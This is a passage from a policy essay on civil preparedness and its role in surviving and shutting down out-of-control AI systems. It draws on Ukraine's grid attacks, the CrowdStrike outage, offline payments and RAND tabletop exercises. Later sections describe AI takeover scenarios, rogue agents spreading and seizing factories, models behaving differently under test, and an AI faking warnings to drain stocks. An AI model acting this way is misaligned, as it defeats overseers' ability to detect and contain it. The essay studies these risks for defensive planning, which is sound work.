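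It was a small test, though. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the American electricity industry's security center (E-ISAC) and the SANS Institute, rates the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because few consumers lost power and the outage was short. Crews could reach some 50 substations in an evening, but a nationwide failure would require far more crews at once. The breakers were also undamaged, and working by hand returned the grid to a state that engineers already understood. If an AI system had spent years balancing thousands of small generators in ways that nobody followed closely, engineers would also have to work out how to balance the grid after closing the breakers.

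After that, Ukraine supplemented manual work with other defenses. Hackers attacked the grid again in 2016, but in April 2022 defenders discovered and stopped an attack on high-voltage substations that would have cut power to an estimated two million people. The IEA credits this improvement to several measures, including strict separation of the networks that run equipment from those used for office work. Such separation would be just as useful against an AI system that had got into a company's email.

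### Moving the state's data abroad

In other ways Ukraine became more digital during the war. Until February 2022, the government kept much of its data on servers in its own buildings, where a missile could destroy it. A week before the invasion, parliament passed a law that made it possible to move data to commercial cloud services. Amazon then sent suitcase-sized storage devices through Poland, and over the following months ministries, universities and companies copied their records to data centers elsewhere in Europe. Russia hit a government data center early in the war, but because there were copies abroad, such strikes could not wipe out the state's records.

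Satellite internet similarly replaced damaged communications. About an hour before the invasion, a cyberattack disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network, which Ukrainian users depended on. It also cut off a German energy company's remote monitoring of more than 5,800 wind turbines. Two days later, Ukraine's digital minister publicly asked Elon Musk for Starlink terminals, and the first ones arrived on 28 February. Starlink has since kept soldiers, hospitals and repair crews online. When it failed worldwide for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025, a senior Ukrainian commander reported that it was down along the entire front.

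Both moves worked well against missiles, but they left Ukraine relying on a few foreign companies and on software that its own engineers could not inspect or run by themselves. Copies in several countries can still all fail together if one faulty system writes to all of them.

### Kyivstar and the state registers

On 12 December 2023, hackers disabled Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million subscribers. Calls began to return the next day, but Kyivstar didn't restore all its services until 20 December. Illia Vitiuk, then head of the cybersecurity department at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the hackers had been inside the network since at least May and had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers.

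The Kyivstar outage also disabled some card terminals and cash machines, as well as air-raid sirens in parts of the country. In Lviv, workers had to switch off the streetlights by hand because the lighting system used Kyivstar's network.

People queued for SIM cards from the two rival operators or used fixed internet connections. The three companies had set up a backup arrangement in 2022 that let customers use a rival's network when their own had no signal. It failed because the rival network had to check each customer with Kyivstar's central systems, which were down. The arrangement could handle the loss of a mast but not of the operator's core, so independent competitors were a better backup.

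A year later, on 19 December 2024, a cyberattack shut down the justice ministry's state registers, including records of births, marriages, property and companies. The ministry restored the most important ones over the following weeks, and full recovery took about a month. In the meantime, registry offices recorded births, marriages and deaths on paper, to be typed in later. Property sales were harder to handle this way because a notary could not safely transfer an apartment without checking who owned it, so many sales had to wait.

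A pro-Russian group claimed to have deleted the ministry's backups as well, including copies in Poland. The ministry recovered its data, so the claim was at least exaggerated. But the attack shows the limits of working on paper, because clerks can record a new birth by hand but can't find an old property record that exists only in a database. For such records, a government would need a recent offline or printed copy and staff who know how to search it.

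### How much was preparation?

How much credit to give Ukraine's preparedness, rather than its volunteers or foreign aid, is a matter of judgment, because we can't observe how the war would have gone without the volunteers or the aid. The IEA describes many of Ukraine's energy measures as improvised, and says planning them earlier would have been cheaper and more systematic.

The best evidence that preparation helps is a comparison of Kharkiv and Kyiv. The IEA judges that in January 2026 Kharkiv was better prepared than Kyiv, despite being close to the front, because it had installed heat pumps, small plants producing heat and power, and mobile boilers. Russia still disrupted heating in Kharkiv, according to OSW. The two cities also faced different attacks, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

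Volunteers probably mattered most in the first weeks of the invasion, when the territorial brigades were unfinished and official supply was chaotic. They were good at tasks that needed many people and local knowledge, but they could not manufacture equipment such as transformers, and the electricity system has depended much more on trained employees.

Foreign aid has become more important as Ukraine's own reserves have run down. Partners have supplied electricity and equipment, and they paid about 70 percent of the cost of the gas that the state company Naftogaz imported in 2025. Recovery will need far more aid. The fifth joint damage assessment by Ukraine, the World Bank, the EU and the UN put direct damage at $195.1 billion by the end of 2025, according to UN Ukraine's *World Bank, United Nations and the European Union issues Rapid Damage*. Ukraine's Ministry of Energy estimates that rebuilding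 and modernizing the energy sector will cost $90.6 billion over ten years. In a worldwide AI failure, there might be no unaffected country to send aid.

Limits on Russia's attacks also helped. OSW explains that most Russian drones carry too little explosive to destroy a large facility, so crews can usually repair the damage within hours. Russia also cannot attack nuclear plants the way it attacks other power stations. Ballistic missiles do much worse damage, and Ukraine can stop them only with Patriot interceptors. It had received about 650 of these since 2022. In *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025), the IEA still considered air defense the best protection for energy sites. If more missiles had got through, preparedness on the ground would have looked much less successful.

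Ukraine's grid probably survived the first two years mostly because of its inherited surplus, its repair crews and the limits of Russia's weapons. Since 2024, the surplus has disappeared and Ukraine has relied more on imports and foreign equipment. Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Lessons from last winter* that Ukraine avoided a system collapse in 2025–26 but that the system remained highly vulnerable. Of these advantages, the repair crews would be the easiest for another country to create.

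## Would these reserves still work if digital systems could not be trusted?

Ukraine's repair crews could usually see what Russia had broken. Much of what total defense countries keep in reserve is harder to inspect by eye. Officials find goods in a database, call up reservists from a register and send instructions by email, while the public pays for food by card. A country could have full warehouses and trained people and still fail to bring them together. How it should prepare depends on whether its digital systems stop working or keep running but produce false information.

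### Systems that stop and systems that give false answers

People usually notice an outage within minutes, because screens go blank or messages fail to send, and they can switch to whatever alternative they have prepared. Corrupted data is worse because everything seems to work. Suppose a stock database lists 4,000 boxes of insulin at a depot that holds 400. Nobody has any reason to doubt the figure until the trucks arrive, and by then an official may have promised the same boxes to several hospitals. Backups may not help, because a system that copies its records every night also copies the errors.

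An outage can also mislead people who rely on alarms that send alerts online, because they take silence to mean that all is well. According to *The Microsoft Outage Left 15 Hotel Guests Poisoned by Chlorine* (Paganini, 2026), a German hotel's chlorine alarm failed to warn anyone during a worldwide Microsoft outage in November 2026 because it sent its alerts by email, and the gas poisoned 15 guests.

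People need another way to do the job during an outage, but to catch false data they need another way to find out what is true, which often means going to look. A depot manager can check a random sample instead of counting everything. If one record in ten is false, checking 22 gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one false record. A sample that size would probably miss a more selective change, such as one to the insulin records alone, so staff should fully count the few goods that people would die without.

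A tank of diesel is easy to find and measure, but a medical store with thousands of products is nearly useless without a list of what is where. Finland also keeps its warehouse locations secret, so few people would know where to go if the register failed. A printed list in a safe at each regional office would solve this cheaply, though it could be stolen.

### Ten depots that share a program

Planners usually guard against losing a depot by having more depots than they need. This works well if depots fail for separate reasons, but much less well if one cause can disable many of them at once (a common-cause failure), as an example with invented figures shows.

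Suppose a region has ten depots and needs seven of them to deliver. Each has a 0.9 probability of being available, independent of the others. The plan fails if four or more depots are unavailable. Adding the binomial probabilities of losing exactly four depots, exactly five, and so on up to ten gives a failure probability of about 1.3 percent.

Now suppose all ten depots use the same stock software, and there is a 2 percent chance that a fault in it disables them all. The plan fails if the software fails, or if the software works (a 98 percent chance) and too many depots fail separately:

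0.02 + 0.98 × 0.013 ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 percent.

No number of extra depots can bring the total chance of failure below 2 percent. With twenty depots and fourteen needed, the chance of too many separate failures drops to about 0.2 percent, but the total stays near 2.2 percent.

| Arrangement | Plan fails from separate causes | Plan fails from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| 10 depots, 7 needed, no shared software | 1.3% | 1.3% |
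| 10 depots, 7 needed, shared software | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| 20 depots, 14 needed, shared software | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 10 depots, 7 needed, shared software, paper fallback | 1.3% | 1.5% |

The last row shows the result if staff can run the depots from paper lists nine times out of ten when the software fails. This paper backup does more good than ten new depots and costs far less.

Buying from a second supplier can increase the risk of failure. If the region splits its twenty depots evenly between two programs, each with its own 2 percent chance of failing, the total chance of failure rises to about 4.2 percent, because the region needs fourteen depots and losing either program leaves it with at most ten. A second program helps only if the depots that use it can meet the region's needs on their own.

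The 2 percent figure for shared failures is the weak point of any such calculation. A planner can use a single depot's records to estimate how often it fails, but shared failures are rare and a new program has no history of them.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American company, makes security software that businesses and governments install to detect attacks on their computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. The update was live for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organizations that run critical services. Bloomberg Government's *States Face Service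 Disruptions Amid Global CrowdStrike Upheaval* (2024) notes that 41 US states used the company's software, so most states shared the same weakness even though each has its own government and emergency services.

The update required the software to examine 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20, and computers crashed when it tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that an automatic checker approved the file because its designers had also assumed there would be 21. Earlier tests had accepted any value in the 21st field, so they missed the error. Using one AI system to check another could fail in the same way, since two models from the same developer may well share a mistake. CrowdStrike also sent the file to all its customers at once. It now releases such files in stages and lets customers decide when to install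 them.

Withdrawing the update did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines reset 40,000 servers manually, and its chief executive put the cost at half a billion dollars in five days (New Hampshire Public Radio (2024)). By 22 July the airline had canceled more than 5,500 flights. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its installations on Windows were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

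Delta had plenty of pilots and flight attendants throughout the outage. The system that matched them to flights took the longest to recover because, Delta said at the time, it needed the most manual work to synchronize. An outage can turn into a data problem because people and aircraft keep moving while the computers are down, so the records are out of date when the computers restart.

Koenig (2024) reports in *Delta still hasn't totally recovered from the CrowdStrike outage* that some airlines, including Southwest and Alaska, did not use CrowdStrike and canceled relatively few flights. Using different software protected Southwest from CrowdStrike's mistake, but not from weaknesses in its own systems. In December 2022, it had canceled nearly 17,000 flights over 15 days after trouble with its crew-scheduling system slowed its recovery from a winter storm.

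Several emergency services kept running by using older methods. In Phoenix, staff answered 911 calls and recorded callers' details by hand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage*. Police and other first responders in New York relied on their radios (Firehouse's *Massive Global Technolgy Outage Disrupts 9-1-1 Service, Grounds Flights*). In Alaska, however, many 911 centers stopped working altogether.

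The CrowdStrike outage was an easy case in one respect, because nobody was trying to keep the computers broken. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 also worked to obstruct the recovery, and a misaligned AI system might do the same.

### When spare capacity spreads the failure

The outage that silenced the hotel's alarm began on 12 November 2026. A defect in Windows had gone unnoticed in the servers that connect users to Microsoft's email service. That day, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the messaging service Teams had moved onto the same servers, and North American usage was at its peak. Microsoft (2026) concluded that the servers could have handled these conditions without the defect. Instead, they stopped responding, and the service automatically redistributed their traffic. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*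 (2026) describes the result as a cascading failure.

The depot example leaves out this danger because it assumes that a failed depot does not affect the others. In practice, a failed depot's orders go to its neighbors, which may then fail under the load.

During the outage, Britain's Supreme Court could not receive email, and New York City's emergency management department warned residents that they might have trouble reaching city agencies. ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026) reports that some services involving Claude, Anthropic's AI system, were also affected. An office that planned to use another company's AI if Microsoft failed might therefore have found that AI disrupted too.

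Health services had to improvise. Cunningham (2026), in *HSE, Cork councils and State services hit by global Microsoft outage*, reports that Ireland's health service agreed alternative arrangements for prescriptions with medical organizations. In Britain, doctors, pharmacies and ambulance services had problems. Lowden and Pye (2026), in *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage*, report that Northern Ireland does not rely primarily on Microsoft because it buys its computer systems regionally. England had agreed earlier that year to give Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to half a million health workers. The outage also disrupted Copilot, so staff who had come to rely on it could have lost it and their email at the same time.

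*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major cloud outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, none of which requires an attacker.

### Calling people up and keeping in touch

Reservists may be the easiest reserve to mobilize without a network, if they already know where to report. The state then only has to get one short message to them, by radio or loudspeaker or through neighbors. A Swiss soldier who has returned to the same unit for several refresher courses can find it without an app. Newly trained volunteers, or people assigned to unfamiliar work, would be much harder to organize this way.

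False data could do more harm than missing data. If someone corrupted Finland's list of key staff exempt from mobilization, the army might call up the engineers who were trying to restore power. To guard against this, employers could keep their own signed copies and give each exempt worker a paper certificate.

Radio is the usual backup for a failed phone network. WDEZ reports that Sweden and Finland have signed contracts with KNL, a Finnish manufacturer, for radios that carry voice and data over long distances without satellites. These radios don't depend on a foreign satellite company, but they still run on KNL's own software. A village that mostly needs to send spoken messages would also benefit from an old-fashioned voice radio that a volunteer can repair.

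Kongsberg, a Norwegian municipality of about 27,000 people, has made such preparations. Its officials decided they were not ready after a flood in 2007 and a 2016 exercise that simulated a four-day power cut. They listed more than 30 vulnerabilities and bought generators for the town hall, medical facilities and old people's homes. The health authorities also print and file critical patient data once a week in case of a cyberattack.

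The satellite phones caused more trouble. Kongsberg bought its first ones in 2017 and found that they could connect only from the local graveyard, which emergency planning officer Odd John Resser called "not practical" at minus 20°C. In November 2024 officials discovered that the second system was broken. They then chose a Norwegian satellite provider over an American one because they wanted national control in an emergency. The story appears in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nordic nations embrace total defence as the risk of sabotage and war* (2025). Other towns may have equipment that they, unlike Kongsberg, have never tested.

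Weekly printing is a sensible compromise. A printout can be up to seven days old, so a nurse would still have to ask a patient about any recent change in medication. Printing also does not protect against errors already in the database on printing day. No software fault could alter the paper, though, and if the health authorities kept several weeks of printouts, staff could compare them to see when a record had changed. Few governments could print everything, and Estonia's idea of a "minimum viable state" is one way to decide which functions and records matter most.

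### Paying for food

An ordinary card payment fails if the shop's terminal cannot reach the customer's bank for approval. Since 1 July 2026, most adults in Sweden have been able to pay by card for food, medicines and fuel even when the connection is down.

*Offline payments*, a page from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, describes how a card payment works without a connection. The customer inserts the card and enters the PIN. The chip on the card approves the purchase itself, up to a set amount, and the terminal saves the transaction. When the connection returns, the terminal sends the saved transactions, the merchant is paid, and the bank deducts the money from the customer's account. Shops should be able to store up to seven days of payments.

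The Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) gives the agreed limits. Shops can accept at least 2,000 kronor (about €200) per purchase at the bank's risk, and each new card should cover at least a week of a household's essential purchases. The banks have in effect agreed to let some customers overdraw their accounts, so people who do not qualify for an overdraft cannot get an offline card. Most of them are under 18, but they presumably include some of the poorest adults. Contactless payments and cards stored on a phone do not work offline.

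This design works well in an outage because it moves the decision from a distant computer to the customer's card. It would probably do little against corrupted data, because terminals must always try to reach the bank before they allow an offline payment. If the bank's system were running but wrongly refused everyone, the offline function might never start.

Cash does not have this problem. Since 1 July 2026, Swedish food shops and chemists have had to accept it at staffed checkouts, with some exceptions, under a law described in the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*. The Riksbank's *New recommendations for public payment preparedness* (2026) advises households to keep cards from two different networks and 1,000 kronor in cash per adult, meant to cover a week's essentials. It also encourages people to use cash now and then, so that the companies that transport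 and count it stay in business.

About eight in ten people told the Riksbank that they had some cash at home, but getting more in a crisis could be difficult. Official figures count ICA supermarkets as places to withdraw cash, but the stores serve only customers of two banks, and only when there is enough in the till. Many small businesses say they would use Swish, a mobile payment service, if the internet failed, but Swish needs the internet too. The Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026) announces a study of whether Swish could work offline.

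The central bank has also begun to inspect the twelve companies that matter most for payments. According to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026), they sufficiently met its requirements in the first round, which covered only peacetime crises. Inspectors planned to check wartime requirements in 2026. Denmark and Norway had similar offline card systems either working or on the way by March 2025, according to nocash.ro's *Sweden’s Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak* (2025).

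### Proving who is giving the orders

A depot manager who receives an order to release fuel has to decide whether it is genuine. Normally the sender's email address or the voice on the phone is enough to tell. If networks are down, the order may never arrive, and if they are compromised, a false order may look genuine.

Meeting in person avoids both problems. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* recommends a physical operations center where American agencies would sit together, because an attack might degrade digital communications. It also finds that CISA, which coordinates the US response to cyberattacks, has no clear power to direct the other agencies. Officials in one room could recognize each other, but they would still have to agree on who was in charge.

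A depot several hundred kilometers away needs a different method. Officials could give each manager a sealed list of code words on paper, or require the manager to call back on a number from a printed directory. They could also require two people from separate offices to confirm any large release. Armies have long used such methods, which cost very little. These checks slow releases down, so a manager should be able to release small quantities without them.

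Needing fewer orders is better still, which is an advantage of the Swiss cantons' freedom to act without Bern. Swedish authorities tell every household in a brochure that any report that Sweden has given up resistance is false, whoever seems to have sent it. They can settle this question in advance because the right answer never changes, but most orders in a crisis, such as which hospital gets the fuel, depend on circumstances that nobody can specify beforehand.

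### AI inside the preparations

Some of the systems that would have to cope with a failure of AI already use it, including Ukraine's power grid. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, writes that governments are rapidly adding AI to everything from administration to national defense. In 2025, NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled program from the American company Palantir that helps commanders combine information and plan operations. For early warning, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI forecasting model operationally in February 2025.

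Logistics may be the hardest area to track, because so much of it belongs to private companies. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of firms that already use AI. Almost a quarter used AI agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature way of governing them. If a Swiss company that holds compulsory stocks lets an agent manage its warehouse, the agent may be managing part of the national reserve even though no emergency planner decided that it should.

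Planners have good reasons to use AI. Floods, storms and cyberattacks happen every year, while loss of control over AI may never happen, and people could die if a planner refuses a better flood forecast. AI could also help where trained people are scarce, such as by sorting thousands of damage reports for a small command staff. CSIS argues that companies should build AI systems to find and repair weaknesses quickly, since attackers will also use AI.

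Jackson worries about how accidents spread. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways with little slack between them. AI agents act quickly and unpredictably inside systems that are already like this, so Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" to become a regular part of life. Stockpiles add slack because people can draw on them when a delivery is late. An AI system that cut inventories to match predicted demand would look efficient, but it would remove that slack, and a bad prediction could then cause shortages.

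A workable compromise is to keep the old method in use after adopting a new one, as weather forecasters do. The European center still runs its older, physics-based model alongside its AI model, so forecasters know to look more closely when the two disagree sharply. But both models start from the same estimate of current conditions, so false observations could make both wrong. A depot could apply the same compromise by keeping its stock software and, one day a year, filling its orders from the printed list and a physical count.

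## Would preparedness make it easier to shut down AI systems that are out of control?

Stocks, paper lists and trained crews could help people live through an AI failure, and could also affect the earlier decision of whether to shut the AI down at all. Containment means stopping an AI system from acting freely by cutting off what it runs on, such as data centers, networks or power. People depend on the same things, so a government that has made no preparations may hesitate to shut them down until it is too late.

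### What containment would do to people

Gruetzemacher divides containment into three classes by how much infrastructure it takes away, though he admits that the boundaries are blurred.

| Class | What the authorities do | Likely harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolate one system, or shut down a single facility at most | Little from the containment itself |
| 1 | Shut down groups of data centers, restrict networks, disable autonomous robots | Heavy economic losses, and severe shortages if it lasts for days |
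| 2 | Shut down power and production over a wide area | Loss of medical care, food and water, perhaps for billions of people |

The step from Class 0 to Class 1 would probably be large. A system that had spread beyond one data center would be unlikely to occupy only two or three, so officials might have few options between closing one building and disrupting a whole network.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which cut systems off automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way when prices fall too fast. Against a hostile system, he prefers deliberate escalation, in which officials authorize each step and keep it in force until they verify that the threat is gone. He mostly rejects automatic breakers for Class 2, because a shutdown triggered by a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe. A Class 2 shutdown would need approval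 at the highest political level and verification with extremely high confidence, but he concedes that reaching such confidence may take time.

Containment also has to last until technicians have removed any surviving copies of the hostile system, which could otherwise start again when services return. The harm to people would grow in the meantime. Switzerland's food stocks would give the technicians two to four months at best, and only if people could distribute the food without the networks. According to Gruetzemacher, the only certain method is to leave some of the containment in place indefinitely, for example by restoring power but not networks. He doubts that any government would do this unless the damage was already close to existential. The choice would be less desperate for a country whose hospitals and shops had practiced working offline.

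### Two kinds of resilience

Gruetzemacher recommends one kind of resilience that keeps containment possible however capable AI systems become. Engineers would rely on physical and mathematical limits instead of trying to outwit the AI. For example, robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorization, and power plants could keep a physical off switch that nobody can override through a network.

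The other kind of preparedness lets people survive the side effects of containment. Leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know that people will still have food and medicine.

Civil preparedness would mainly help people live through a shutdown of AI systems, rather than help carry it out. Finland's grain reserve, for example, would feed people while data centers were off. Manual controls would help with both. Ukrainian crews restored power in 2015 by closing circuit breakers by hand, and they could have cut power by opening them the same way.

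Gruetzemacher thinks building resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development and could begin immediately. That may be optimistic, since Sweden decided in 2015 to rebuild its civil defense but did little about it until 2022. He also complains that no state has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. The Finnish and Swiss stockpiles are a partial answer, although planners sized them to cover interrupted trade, not a long shutdown of domestic infrastructure.

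### When is a shutdown worth its cost?

A simple calculation shows how stocks could change the decision. Let *p* be the probability that an AI system will cause a catastrophe if nobody stops it, *s* the chance that a shutdown works, *L* the loss that a successful shutdown avoids, and *C* the cost of the shutdown. A government gains from acting when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*s* × *L*).

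Suppose an AI system would do 100 units of damage if it were out of control, shutting it down would do 10, and the shutdown works half the time. The government then does better to shut it down only if the probability that it is out of control is above 10 / (0.5 × 100), or 20 percent. If stockpiles and practiced crews cut the damage from a shutdown to 2, this threshold drops to 4 percent. These figures are invented, but the threshold always falls in proportion to the damage from the shutdown.

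Preparedness can also decide whether an unreliable shutdown is worth trying at all:

| Chance that the shutdown works | Threshold at a cost of 10 | Threshold at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 20% | 4% |
| 10% | 100% | 20% |

In the last row, an unprepared government would have to be certain of catastrophe for the expected benefit of a shutdown to match its harm, while a prepared one could justify a shutdown at a one-in-five chance. If the system is too capable to contain, a shutdown has no chance of success, so no stockpile would justify one.

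The chance of shutting down an out-of-control AI depends partly on where it is running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that governments may need the ability to shut AI down in an emergency, and considers a shutdown relatively straightforward while the systems are confined to data centers. It would be much harder once they had spread. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines extreme measures against a system that has spread worldwide, and Gruetzemacher cites Vermeer for the view that a complete shutdown of the global internet would be particularly difficult.

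The formula also leaves out the effect of delay. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 and officials put its probability at 10 percent. A shutdown today would work half the time, but after a week's investigation it would work only one time in ten. Acting today avoids an expected loss of 5. That justifies a shutdown that costs a prepared government 2, but not one that costs an unprepared government 10, so the unprepared government waits. If the investigation then proves that the danger is real, a shutdown avoids an expected loss of 10 and costs 10, so the government gains nothing from its certainty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a similar problem. By the last of its five warning levels, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed, harm is widespread and few options for containment remain.

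Gruetzemacher proposes a slightly different rule, which sets the threshold for each class at roughly the damage that containment itself would cause. This keeps the response proportionate, but officials will act late if they count only damage that has already happened. Weighing the probability of future damage lets them act before anyone is hurt.

Some losses can't sensibly be given a number. If a government treats human extinction as an infinite loss, then under the formula it should shut everything down at the slightest suspicion. The deaths that a shutdown causes are just as hard to quantify. A patient who needs a ventilator at home could die in a power cut however much grain the country has stored, and an average loss of 2 could hide many such deaths. Preparing for a shutdown would therefore have to include finding these patients and getting them generators.

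The formula also treats the loss as fixed. A well-stocked country might suffer less from both the catastrophe and the shutdown, which would push the threshold back up a little. If stocks cut the cost from 10 to 2 and the loss from 100 to 80, the threshold is 5 percent, compared with 4 percent if the loss stayed at 100. The formula leaves out other countries too. Gruetzemacher accepts that no single nation could manage a major incident involving a widely distributed system without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. A prepared country might go through its own shutdown while the system kept running in a neighboring country.

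### What officials knew in RAND's exercises

To use the formula, officials would need at least rough values for its terms. Four exercises run in 2025 by RAND, an American research organization, suggest that they would have trouble finding any. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on the exercises, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers and faced a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of whom had held top posts. The others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

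Each session lasted two hours. In the first half, a huge cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, for reasons nobody understood.

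The players first had to determine whether China or an AI system had launched the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move against China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was an AI system, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks, and they could hardly seek that help while moving against China. Some measures made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

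Players in all four sessions wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but they thought the US government was poorly equipped to do it. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Private companies own most of the systems, and many of the robots may have come from abroad. Some players suggested that off switches would have to be physically built into the machines, because a compromised machine might not respond to a command to stop.

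They were also unsure what their emergency measures would do to the economy and society, which is the cost in the formula, and asked for more analysis. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, as well as communications they could trust. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario.

In the two sessions where the public's role came up, the players never agreed on what it should be. Some wanted civilians to help, as in civil defense, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others worried that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Total defense countries partly address this by assigning people tasks beforehand, but none has told residents how to respond to robots.

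The exercises were small, and RAND chose many of the participants for their interest in AI. The AI system in the scenario had already spread worldwide, so it is not surprising that participants were pessimistic about stopping it. The results are better evidence of what officials would not know in a crisis than of what a government would decide.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found much the same gap in written plans: there are no clear thresholds for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Governments rely heavily on developers to detect it, mostly through tests before release and their own monitoring, but a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Containment might also fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. The report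 recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, that developers rehearse their escalation procedures, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents.

European officials had similar difficulties in 2026. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. Because nobody had agreed beforehand on what counted as a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

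The fictional government had also publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a strategic asset. Food stocks do not reduce these political consequences, so ministers could still be unwilling to turn off an AI system even if the country were ready to live without it.

### False alarms and missed ones

A government with a lower threshold acts on weaker evidence, so more of its shutdowns will turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose a government receives 12 serious warnings over some years. Two have a 25 percent chance of being real and ten have a 5 percent chance, so on average one of the 12 is real. As before, a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 and a shutdown works half the time. The unprepared government, with a threshold of 20 percent, acts only on the two stronger warnings, while the prepared government, with a threshold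 of 4 percent, acts on all 12.

| | Without stocks (shutdown costs 10) | With stocks (shutdown costs 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdowns | 2 | 12 |
| Expected false alarms | 1.5 | 11 |
| Total cost of shutdowns | 20 | 24 |
| Expected loss avoided | 25 | 50 |
| Expected total loss, including shutdowns | 95 | 74 |

The prepared country has about seven times as many false alarms and still does better overall. But the table uses a cost of 2 for every shutdown, which is right only if the country refills its stocks between shutdowns and people keep cooperating. After several false alarms, residents might ignore instructions and companies might sue the government. A hostile state or an AI system could also fake warnings to drain the stocks. Stix and colleagues warn that without a usable definition of loss of control, people may apply the term to lesser incidents and make the real danger seem speculative.

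Reversible steps that cause little disruption would help. A government could respond to a 5 percent warning by isolating a single system and save wider measures for stronger evidence, which is roughly what Gruetzemacher's classes are for. It could also treat a justified false alarm as a drill and find out which hospitals had trouble.

At present, governments may be more likely to miss real incidents than to overreact. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and tests them on ten incidents. The criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, but slow harms were much harder to catch because each instance looked minor by itself. Existing laws have the same weakness, and they often require reporting only after harm has occurred. Under California's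 Senate Bill 53, even the escape or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

Preparedness cannot make up for the lack of a warning, because a government that never receives one has no decision to make. Gradual dependence on AI may produce no warning. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux says there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose their ability to shape their own future, and that the loss could feel like a convenience. A threshold is little use against such a gradual loss. A yearly test of which services still work without AI would be more likely to reveal it.

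### Would preparation encourage riskier use?

If a country can survive an AI failure, its companies and ministries may become more willing to hand critical work to AI. Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risks because they expect to be protected from the results. Jackson sees an advantage in resilience because well-prepared countries could gain more from AI despite recurring accidents, but that also gives them a reason to use more AI.

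In the example with 12 warnings, preparation cuts the expected total loss from 95 to 74. But if riskier use of AI increased the number of warnings of both kinds by more than about 28 percent, the prepared country would end up worse off than the unprepared one. The margin is narrow because half of all shutdowns still fail, and stockpiles reduce the harm a shutdown causes but don't stop an AI system that has escaped it.

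Nobody has measured whether civil preparedness makes people use AI less carefully. Any effect seems weaker for a household with a week's food than for a power company that knows the state will supply generators if its automation fails. The state could limit this effect by making the company pay for the generators, and by ignoring emergency stocks when it decides which services may depend on AI.

### Would a prepared country deter an AI system?

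Gruetzemacher also claims that resilience would deter a hostile AI system from trying to take control. A takeover would be harder to plan if people could manage without the infrastructure the system had seized, and the system would have more reason to expect the government to order a shutdown. Deterrence is irrelevant to accidental loss of control, which involves no plan that a system could abandon.

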